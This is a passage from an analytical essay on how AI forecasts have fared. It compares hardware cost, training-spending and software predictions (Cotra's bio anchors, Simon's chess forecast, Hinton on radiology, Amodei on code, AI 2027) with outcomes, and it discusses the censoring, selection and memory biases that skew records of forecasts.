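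Cotra's starting level was a bigger error than the halving time. In 2022 Cotra raised it from 0.4 to 3.8 quintillion, for three reasons that Hadshar quotes. Cotra had based the original figure on a chip that was about to be replaced by one two to three times better per dollar. Cotra had also used public rental prices, when big companies paid two to three times less, and had assumed that training runs used a third of a chip's peak speed, when they had since reached about half. Together, these corrections multiply the starting level by between 6 and 13.5, which is enough to explain the 9.5-fold revision. At Cotra's assumed rate, hardware would have needed about eight years to improve that much.

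The superforecasters made the simpler mistake of using faulty data. Five of the eight forecasters in one team did so, and many took their prices from an outdated Wikipedia article. As a result, some predicted future prices worse than those buyers could already get. Their question was also about retail prices, without the discounts that Cotra allowed for, so the two forecasts are not exactly comparable.

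Epoch AI's 1.7-year doubling time also deserves some caution. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A three-year trend that includes such a jump could easily look different after another three years. But a longer comparison also gives a doubling every 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful, a 37-fold gain per dollar in nine years. An older Epoch AI study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found doubling times of 2.07 years for the graphics chips that machine learning researchers used and 2.95 years for top-performing ones. On this evidence, Cotra's 2.5 years is about right or a little pessimistic.

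### How chips improved without much cheaper transistors

Cotra never expected transistors to do most of the work. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the sources of a 144-fold improvement that the report considered possible over about 20 years:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Research costs spread over longer-lived designs | 2 |
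| Lower sale prices as improvement slows | 2 |
| Economies of scale and further specialisation | 2 |

A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years. If transistors had contributed nothing, the other four factors would still have given a 48-fold gain, or a doubling every 3.6 years.

Nvidia's chips have followed this pattern. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), the H100 was about nine times as fast as the V100, from two generations earlier, and cost about 1.5 times as much. Yet the price per transistor rose between the A100, the generation in between, and the H100.

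Much of the gain came from using shorter numbers. A chip can store a number in 32 bits, 16, 8 or 4, and the circuits that multiply short numbers are much smaller, so more fit on the same silicon. Neural networks tolerate the rounding well. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding that specialisation of this kind had raised price-performance by up to a factor of ten, on top of a doubling every two years. But engineers can make this gain only once. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is a single bit. Epoch AI's series largely leaves this gain out, because it multiplies each chip's operations by their length in bits.

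Specialised circuits also give mostly a one-time gain. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how Nvidia supplemented its general-purpose units with Tensor Cores, which are built for the matrix multiplication that neural networks consist of. Once most of a chip does matrix multiplication, little of it is left to convert to specialised units.

Larger packages make a chip more powerful without making its transistors any cheaper. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, join two big pieces of silicon in one module, with fast memory alongside. Most of the benefit per dollar therefore has to come from moving data shorter distances. In her report, Cotra put communication at 70% to 80% of the cost of a graphics chip and thought that keeping memory closer could cut the total by a factor of three. Chip makers can enlarge packages repeatedly, but even if communication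 became free, the remaining 20% to 30% of the cost would cap the gain at a factor of three to five.

Buyers have mostly not yet benefited from lower profit margins on AI chips. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025, partly because Epoch AI bases the TPU's cost on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of Nvidia's chips includes Nvidia's margin. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, performance per dollar could jump without any technical progress, though again only once.

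### Rents and memory prices in 2026

Epoch AI's price series stops at the end of 2025, so it misses a rise in chip rental prices in 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month. Older chips like the H100 normally lose value, but companies that could not get enough of the newest chips were renting H100s instead. The cloud company Nebius raised its prices for Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October and for one type of server memory by about 41%, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

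Not every measure rose as sharply. H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October transactions, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Newer chips had become expensive by late November, when the implied rental price was $9.52 an hour for one Blackwell model and $10.85 for another (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

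Judged by rental prices, Cotra's estimate that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years looks too optimistic. The 2020 report started from a V100 at about $1 an hour. An H100 is about nine times as fast, so at $2.74 an hour, a renter in October 2026 got 3.3 times as much computing per dollar as six years earlier. That is a doubling every three and a half years, or about every three after inflation. The comparison is rough, because the two prices come from different markets and the later one may reflect a temporary shortage. The slower improvement matters more to small companies than to the biggest AI developers, which own many of their chips or rent them on long contracts.

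Purchase prices and peak speeds leave out things that matter, such as how quickly a chip can read its memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that compares chips on memory and communication as well as raw speed.

### What a slow hardware input does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster assumes that price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, and it actually doubles every 3.5. After ten years, a dollar buys this many times more computing:

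$$2^{10/2.5} = 16 \quad \text{(forecast)} \qquad\qquad 2^{10/3.5} \approx 7.2 \quad \text{(actual)}$$

The forecast is too high by a factor of 2.2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers make up a factor of 2.2 in about six months, and at fourfold a year they need about seven. A decade of slower-than-expected hardware improvement therefore moves the forecast's date by only roughly half a year.

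The same method gives a rough estimate of how much the transistor slowdown held AI back. If transistors had kept getting 25% cheaper each year, instead of 6%, a dollar would have bought almost ten times as many after a decade. Even if all those extra transistors had become extra computing, the gain would equal about 17 months of growth at five times a year, so slower transistor savings held AI back by at most about that long.

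Slow hardware progress matters far more when nothing else is growing. If spending on training were flat, developers would need four years of hardware progress at the slower rate to make up the same factor of 2.2. The superforecasters' answers come close to this case, since they expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. When Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090. Slow spending growth contributed more to this change than any other input.

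### How spending outran the forecasts

The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, with a 90% range of $10 million to $70 million. Some of them thought costs had stopped rising at around $10 million. But Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* cites an estimate that OpenAI had already spent $50 million on training GPT-4 in 2022.

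Estimates of the growth since then vary. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites training costs growing 2.4 times a year, while Epoch AI's newer figure is 3.5 times. Applied to GPT-4's cost, those rates put the largest training run of 2024 at between $290 million and $610 million, at least four times the top of the superforecasters' range. They put the largest run of 2025 at between $0.7 billion and $2.1 billion. Cotra's forecast for 2025, made before anyone had spent $10 million on a published model, was $1 billion.

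The amount of AI computing sold per quarter grew about 40-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's sales data. Spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion to $60 billion in constant dollars, and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. With the same spending and no improvement in chips, the computing sold per quarter would still have grown 16-fold.

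Cotra's model also shows that one slow input can have little effect on a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that, compared with data from Epoch AI, Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but she badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year instead of 200%. Her inputs implied that "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. If chip price-performance had doubled only every 3.5 years and everything else had stayed the same, effective compute would still have grown roughly ninefold a year, and the model's date of around 2050 would still have been too late. A forecaster who pushed the date back after checking only the hardware input would have made the forecast worse.

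Spending cannot offset slow hardware progress forever. Cotra capped spending on a single training run at 1% of the largest economy's output, which for the United States is now about $300 billion. Starting from the estimates for 2025, costs would reach that cap between 2029 and 2032 if they kept growing 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold a year. Growth in the total supply of AI computing has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, their share of the new chips will have to double each year. Developers have also been making training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, which they can't do for long without delaying their next model. Once these sources of growth run out, a one-year error in the hardware doubling time could move a forecast by years instead of months.

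## Have forecasts about software-only AI also run late?

The late forecasts for cars, robots and transistors all depended on physical things that take a long time to build and test, but forecasts about software alone have also run late. The earliest were late by decades. Some from 2025 did better, with delays of months.

### Chess within ten years

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon and Newell (1958) published the speech, which they wrote together, as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the speech's three other ten-year forecasts: that a computer would prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music that critics admired,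 and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, nearly 40 years after the speech and about 29 and a half years after the deadline. Simon and Newell gave no probability, but "within ten years" sets an upper limit, so the forecast was a late miss if they were at all confident in it.

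They were extrapolating from a handful of programs: one found proofs of theorems, one could tell a letter A from a letter O, one played fair checkers, and several played rudimentary chess. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few". Deep Blue eventually won by examining about 200 million positions a second, which no computer of the 1960s could have approached, so this software forecast came true only after decades of cheaper transistors. *ComputerChess History* instead blames the miss on researchers who badly underestimated how complex human thought is and how hard it would be to model, but Deep Blue did not win by thinking like a person.

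Simon never conceded the point. In an email exchange published as Rapaport and Simon (1998), he called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that in the same position he would make them again. That is too generous, since a forecast that takes four times as long as predicted was right only about the direction. The predicted theorem also came late. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996. If that result is too minor to count, the forecast didn't come true until the 2020s.

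Simon's best-known forecast of the 1960s was broader. He wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources, notes that this is usually quoted without its context. Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in work in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some face-to-face services. He was roughly right about which work would be hardest to automate, but at least 46 years too early about when machines could do all of it. Around the end of his twenty years, in the early 1980s, the first commercially successful "expert system" was a program that configured orders for new computers.

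The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in giving ranges. In 1970 he expected that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would exist around 1994, give or take ten years. No such machine existed by December 2026, so it is at least 22 years later than the end of his range, 2004, though Good did not say how likely the range was to be right.

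Some records of early forecasts are unreliable. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found several plain errors in the article. Including this quote in a list of failed forecasts makes the field look more reckless than it was.

### Hinton and the radiologists

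In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, "It might be 10 years". His forecast was therefore for 2021, or roughly 2026 at the latest.

Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, separates Hinton's forecast from his advice. In Gans's account, Hinton had the expertise to judge whether AI could take over diagnosis from images, but whether hospitals would then need fewer radiologists depended on many things outside his field.

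In its narrowest sense, the forecast came true early. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2017 model, CheXNet, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most detect a single finding on one type of scan, and a model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital it was not trained on.

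Results from autumn 2026 are good but uneven. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports a model with an AUC of 89% on outside data. Given one patient with prostate cancer and one without, the model would rate the one with cancer as more suspicious 89% of the time. For *CPVB-RG* (2026), a paper on a report-writing system, three radiologists checked 135 AI-written chest X-ray reports. They judged 60.7% completely correct and another 28.9% correct apart from minor omissions. The other 14 contained false statements or missed something important, although the sample included more unusual findings than a hospital would normally see.

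CT scans are harder because a full report has to describe and measure everything significant in a stack of images. That makes it a good modern example of the ill-structured problems Conversable Economist describes. According to *RadMatch* (2026), only two of 13 CT models made fewer significant errors on chest scans than a stock template did, and only on one dataset.

General-purpose chatbots have improved fastest. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested five of them on 50 difficult cases in September 2025. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported 51% for Google's new model.

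A second version, with 200 cases, followed in 2026. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the best model was nearly level with radiologists on accuracy alone. The main score also counts confidence. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. On this score, radiologists got 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model got 758. The models lagged mostly because they were too confident when wrong, and newer models may already have narrowed that gap.

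Hinton's forecast about images therefore looks late by its first date but close to correct by its second. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) calls a Chinese system published in *Science* that September the first expert-level general imaging AI, though that label comes from a headline.

### Why there are more radiologists than in 2016

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, and about a fifth had been open for more than 60 days.

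A common explanation is that reading scans is only part of the job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Demand also rose, with caseloads up 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

These facts alone cannot explain the growth. If AI had taken over all the image reading, radiologists would have 64% of their old work per case and 25% more cases, so hospitals would need about 20% fewer of them (0.64 × 1.25 = 0.80). The number of radiologists rose instead, mainly because AI has not taken over the reading. By one 2024 estimate, only 48% of radiologists used AI at all.

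Payment rules and insurance are a large part of the reason. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Some malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. Even an accurate model therefore saves less labour than it could, because someone still has to check its work. Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI will reshape radiology* quotes Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz, who warns that even a model more reliable than people on average will make some mistakes that people would not.

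Doctors also have reason to be cautious, because they once adopted such software too soon. American regulators approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare began paying radiologists extra to use it in 2001. By 2010 radiologists used it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But researchers who followed clinics that had adopted it found that the clinics did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancers. Critics usually say the opposite about radiology today, that adoption lags behind what the software can do.

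In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he considered himself wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that hospitals such as the Mayo Clinic already work this way, and that Mayo has more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology.

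### Code and agents in 2025

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within 12 months. He added that programmers would still decide what to build and how to design it. The three-to-six-month range ran from June to September 2025.

Amodei did not say whose code his forecast covered. In October 2025 he said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. If he meant only those companies, the forecast was on time or about a month late, though the share of code written by AI depends on whether throwaway scripts count as much as code that stays in a product. For the software industry as a whole, the forecast was clearly wrong. Even Google, which builds its own models, said that AI produced more than 30% of its new code in April 2025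 and about half in early 2026.

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Nobody has a reliable count for other organizations that write software, such as banks and hospitals. Unless AI's share of their code has already passed 90%, the forecast is at least 15 months late for them, and the delay is still growing.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more careful. He wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps by themselves) "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". The "may" makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, but readers generally took it as a prediction.

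At the end of 2025, general assistants that could book a trip or order food had few regular users, but coding agents had spread quickly. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September. It was less clear whether coding agents had materially changed companies' output. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025, even though they believed the tools had made them faster. Anthropic's own technical staff later estimated that AI roughly doubled their coding speed, but METR's trial is a good reason to distrust such estimates.

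By spring 2026, agents were completing well-specified software projects that would take a person weeks. Altman's forecast now looks right or a few months early for software companies, but it is still hard to tell for most other companies.

### How the AI 2027 forecasters graded themselves

The best evidence comes from *AI 2027*, because its forecasters published numbers and then checked them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which put it about three months behind after nine months.

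| Measure | Forecast for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% by about then; 81% by the end of the year |
| Length of coding task AI could complete at 80% reliability | The model's central path | 1.04 times the forecast pace |
| The same, on the graph published with the scenario | A steeper path, drawn in error | 0.66 times the forecast pace |
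| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |

The 65% figure depends on how the measures are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep these from dominating the result. The median across individual predictions was 84%, so although they graded their own work, they chose the less favorable summary.

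The largest gap was on SWE-bench Verified, where AI's score rose only 2.5 points by mid-2025, compared with a forecast of 13. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the shortfall. OpenAI said in 2026 that many of the problems it had audited had tests that rejected correct solutions, which would limit scores however good the models were.

The AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was also behind its scenario, but for a different reason. The project explained that its starting estimate for early 2025 had been too high, and that METR's trial had come out after the scenario. AI's contribution may have grown at a respectable rate from a lower base.

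The written predictions did better. *AI 2027* predicted that general assistants would struggle to find users in 2025 while coding agents began to change programming, which fairly describes the year. But it overestimated the leading company's lead, predicting three to nine months when the actual lead was two months at most.

Some of the lag has since disappeared. In a later comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast and that valuation was about on track. The scenario's next test is harder, because on its central path AI can complete coding tasks about three working weeks long, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. Reaching that from three hours in April would take more than five doublings in eight months.

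### How these delays differ from the robot delays

| Forecast | Due | Delay | What lagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 1967 | 29 and a half years | Ability |
| Simon: any work a person can do | 1980 | At least 46 years | Ability |
| Hinton: better than radiologists at reading images | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | About five years from the first date | Ability, then adoption |
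| Amodei: 90% of code | September 2025 | About a month at Anthropic; at least 15 months elsewhere | Mostly adoption |
| *AI 2027*: overall pace in 2025 | End of 2025 | About three months | Mostly ability |

The delays at the bottom are short partly because those forecasts came due recently. A forecast due in September 2025 can be at most 15 months late by December 2026, even if it turns out to be as bad as Simon's.

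A fairer measure is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait. Chess took four times as long as forecast. Progress has run at 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, so the developments it forecast are taking about one and a half times as long. Waymo's public driverless service in Phoenix took roughly three times as long as the company expected in early 2018, while Honda's much more modest car was only slightly late. Recent software forecasts look better on this measure than most physical ones, but early software forecasts were as bad as any of those.

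Software is much easier to deploy once it works. A company can give every customer a better coding model on the day it is released, while Waymo has to buy cars and prepare each city, and Tesla has to build a factory. Programmers can also test AI-written code and undo bad changes, so they can use a model that is often wrong. This is why coding agents spread within months of becoming useful.

Radiology software can reach every hospital at once, but a missed tumour may go unnoticed until it is too late to treat. Like a robotaxi, an AI radiologist needs a very low rate of rare mistakes before anyone will let it work alone, and somebody has to be liable for the mistakes that remain. General assistants had a milder version of this problem in 2025, since a customer can't always undo a wrong flight booking, and they spread much more slowly than coding agents.

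## Can a record look lopsided even when the forecasts were fair?

A list of forecasting errors can lean towards "too slow" or "too fast" even if every forecaster on it was perfectly calibrated. The lean depends largely on when someone draws up the list and which forecasts they have heard of.

### Twenty fair forecasts

Suppose forecasters give each of 20 unrelated AI milestones a 10% chance of arriving within two years, 25% within five, 50% within ten, 75% within 20 and 90% within 40. Suppose also that these probabilities are exactly right. The stated range for each milestone runs from year 2 to year 40, and the median is year 10.

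By year 5, about five of the 20 milestones have arrived, all at least five years before their medians. Two of them arrived before year 2, which makes them early misses. The other 15 have not arrived and cannot be late, even against the median, until year 10. A journalist who compares arrival dates with forecasts at year 5 therefore has only five cases, and the forecasters look too slow in all of them.

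| Year of the count | Arrived ahead of the median | Arrived after the median | Not yet arrived | Early misses | Late misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At year 10, every milestone that has arrived is still ahead of its median. But the ten missing milestones are now overdue, so a count that includes them is evenly split. By year 20, five of those ten have arrived late, and a count of arrivals alone still shows twice as many ahead of the median as behind it. Early and late misses take the longest to balance, because no late miss can occur until year 40.

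The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers is still fairly early in this process. Based on the median answers Levermore lists, the 90% date had passed for only nine of the 32 tasks by mid-2026. So any of the 32 tasks could have been an early miss by then, but only those nine could have been a late one.

### Comparing what forecasters expected with what arrived

A fair test asks how many milestones the forecasters expected by a given date and compares that with how many arrived. If they gave milestone $i$ a probability $F_i(t)$ of arriving by year $t$, the expected number is

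$$E(t) = \sum_i F_i(t)$$

If 20 forecasts each gave a 25% chance of arrival by year 5, the expected number of arrivals by then is 20 × 0.25, or five. Five have arrived, so the forecasts pass this check, even though each arrival looked early by itself.

With only 20 milestones, the test can't reliably detect a modest bias. If the forecasts were fair, between two and eight milestones would arrive by year 5 about 93% of the time. If each milestone's true chance of arriving by then were 35% instead of 25%, about seven would arrive, but fair forecasts also produce seven or more about a fifth of the time. Distinguishing a 35% chance from a 25% chance with much confidence would take roughly 100 independent milestones.

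In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Dillon encountered censoring in data from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Six of the seven AI date questions that had an answer had resolved early. Dillon then counted all 41 date questions, including the 34 still open, and found that forecasters had, if anything, expected too much.

Yes-or-no questions with a deadline have the same problem, because they can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a perfect forecaster who knew the exact odds of each. At every check before the last deadline, events had happened more often than the forecasts implied.

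Lehmann then looked at 2,018 resolved events on Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines after the date of the data. One of these was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the measured frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points, which is a lot for 1.7% of the sample.

Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, including those already answered "yes". This throws away good data. Collecting a probability for every year from the start is better, because a scorer can then see what the forecaster expected by any date.

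### Why lists of promises lean late

Company promises skew a list in the other direction. A short deadline leaves little room to be early, and a company with a nearly finished product has little reason to announce a distant date. Most near-term promises therefore come true on time or late. None of the 11 self-driving car forecasts from the 2010s came true early.

Suppose companies in the invented case also make 20 promises for year 2, each with an even chance of being kept. By year 5, they have missed about ten of them. Although all 40 forecasts were fair, someone who reads only the company announcements finds ten late errors and no early ones, while someone who reads only the long-range forecasts finds five early errors and no late ones.

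Published forecasts probably contain too many near dates even when nobody is promoting anything. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. People also tend to join a field because they are optimistic about it.

People who collect predictions can make a record more lopsided by leaving some out. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires passing for a human in conversation, by 2029. One dataset recorded Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's. Kapor's "not by 2029" was also a forecast, but it gave no arrival date to record.

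Surveys have less of this problem because everyone surveyed gets the same question, including people who would never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts compared the two kinds of source and very roughly estimated that public statements predicted human-level AI less than a decade earlier than surveys did. A record built from quotations will therefore contain more cases where the outcome came later than forecast than one built from surveys.

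### What people remember

Most people who say that forecasters are always too slow, or always too optimistic, are going by the examples they remember rather than a count. Psychologists have studied the errors this causes.

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, played people recorded lists of 39 names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Listeners recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. In a separate group asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. If people remember AI forecasts the same way, a few famous errors will seem to outnumber a larger group of obscure ones.

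Memory also depends on whether a prediction has a date. In *Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information*, Madey and Gilovich (1993) found that people remember confirmations better than contradictions when they don't know when to expect the event, and that their recall is more balanced when they do.

Watt, Ashley and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological factors in precognitive dream experiences*, used nearly the same materials with 85 people. Participants read an invented student's diary containing eight dreams. Later events confirmed four and contradicted the other four. For example, a dream of terrible failure might be followed by a rejection, which confirmed it, or by an accepted invitation to go on a date, which contradicted it. On average, participants recalled 2.09 of the four confirmed dream-event pairs and 0.86 of the four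 contradicted ones. Those who believed in the paranormal did no worse than those who didn't.

People also misremember their own forecasts. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes the tendency to find an event more predictable once it has happened. This tendency can distort people's memory of what they said, their view of how likely the event was, or their opinion of their own foresight.

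Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested how well people remember their own forecasts, using Israeli students before and after President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. The students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of a visit and later had to recall them. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which is not clearly more than chance.

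None of these experiments used AI forecasts, so applying them to AI is conjecture. An early arrival usually makes news on a particular day. Todd's main example of underestimation is the solution to a Millennium Prize problem that OpenAI published in September 2026. Newspapers don't report daily on ongoing delays, such as robots still being unable to fold shirts as fast as a shop assistant. This might make early arrivals easier to remember, especially since other research has found that people remember surprises well.

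However, a promise with a date gives people a day to check it. Based on Madey and Gilovich's results, people should remember a failed promise of this kind about as well as a successful one, and Musk's missed deadlines are famous. When something happens sooner than forecast, hindsight bias may even hide the miss from the person who made the forecast. A researcher who gave a breakthrough a 10% chance may, after it happens, remember having said 40%, while someone who confidently expected household robots by 2020 probably remembers that fairly accurately.

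Hindsight may have the opposite effect when people judge someone else's forecasts. Once AI has solved a hard problem, the solution can seem to have been foreseeable, and anyone who predicted it was decades away looks foolish. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* treats misremembering one's own forecast and feeling that an event was foreseeable as separate effects, either of which can occur without the other. People could therefore forget their own early misses while exaggerating everybody else's.

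Some evidence suggests that people can correct for hindsight bias when asked, though a written forecast is still more reliable than a corrected memory. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcomes gave them an average probability of 59%. When the same people were then told to judge as if they didn't know the outcomes, their average fell to 49%.

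### Who repeats which misses

People who write about AI forecasts often want to persuade readers, which affects which errors they repeat. Companies that sell AI benefit when readers hear about sceptics who underestimated progress. Researchers who worry about AI cite the same errors as a reason to prepare early, while sceptics prefer to cite failed promises. All of them may cite real errors and still give a misleading impression of how common each kind is.

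Developments Today's *A prominent AI executive is making the case against the slowdown thesis* describes an essay by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief. Suleyman argues that sceptics repeatedly predicted that AI would hit a wall, each time naming a single obstacle, such as the slowing of Moore's law, a shortage of data or limits on energy. He is largely right that AI kept improving. The sceptics were also right that transistor savings had slowed, but wrong to expect that to stop AI. A list of failed predictions like these also leaves out the products that AI companies promised and delivered late.

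In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky makes the worried researcher's case with examples from older technology. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. These examples support Yudkowsky's main point that a technology can arrive with little warning even for the people building it. They can't show that experts usually expect technologies to arrive later than they do, because they leave out technologies that took decades, as experts had predicted.

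Any list made this way will make forecasters look too pessimistic. The first reader's comment under the essay explains why with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 more rolls, however many they have already made. Just before the winning roll, they still expect 20 but need only one. Their forecast was correct, but it looks far too long to anyone who picks out that moment afterwards. Picking out technologies that haven't arrived yet has the opposite effect, since every forecast whose date has passed will look too optimistic.

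A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, provides a newer example. It says that researchers "generally underestimated" progress during 2023, because respondents to the 2023 survey gave earlier dates than those in 2022. But that change in forecasts doesn't show that any milestone arrived early, and laundry folding was already later than its 2016 median forecast by then.

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. How impressive that is depends on how risky the predictions were. His first prediction for 2026 is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match people at most mental work, won't arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he doubts that many people would publicly disagree. Anyone who says "no" to 17 events that each have a 5% chance should expect to be right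 about 16 times. A list of such predictions also leaves out events that nobody thought to rule out.

Brooks deals with that last problem better than most, because his January 2026 scorecard has sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he missed in 2018. Later that year he retired the long prediction tables, partly because fewer dates were coming due and many fields had gone in unexpected directions. He will still review three sets of technologies every January. This is sensible, but a reader who sees only the new updates will have a smaller and more selective record than the one he began in 2018.

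### Unclear wording and tasks nobody tried

Even with a complete list of forecasts, someone has to decide which events have happened. Levermore judged that ten of the 2016 survey's tasks had been achieved by February 2023, compared with about nine expected, but gave a 90% interval of seven to 15. Seven would suggest that the researchers had been slightly too optimistic, while 15 would mean that they had expected much slower progress than occurred. The uncertainty in his count was larger than the difference between the count and the expected number.

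Scorers can also disagree about a single task. Levermore judged that AI could not yet write a high school history essay that would get high marks. Alexander, writing later in 2023, praised the researchers for having foreseen that it could. New models had come out in between, so both may have been right when they wrote.

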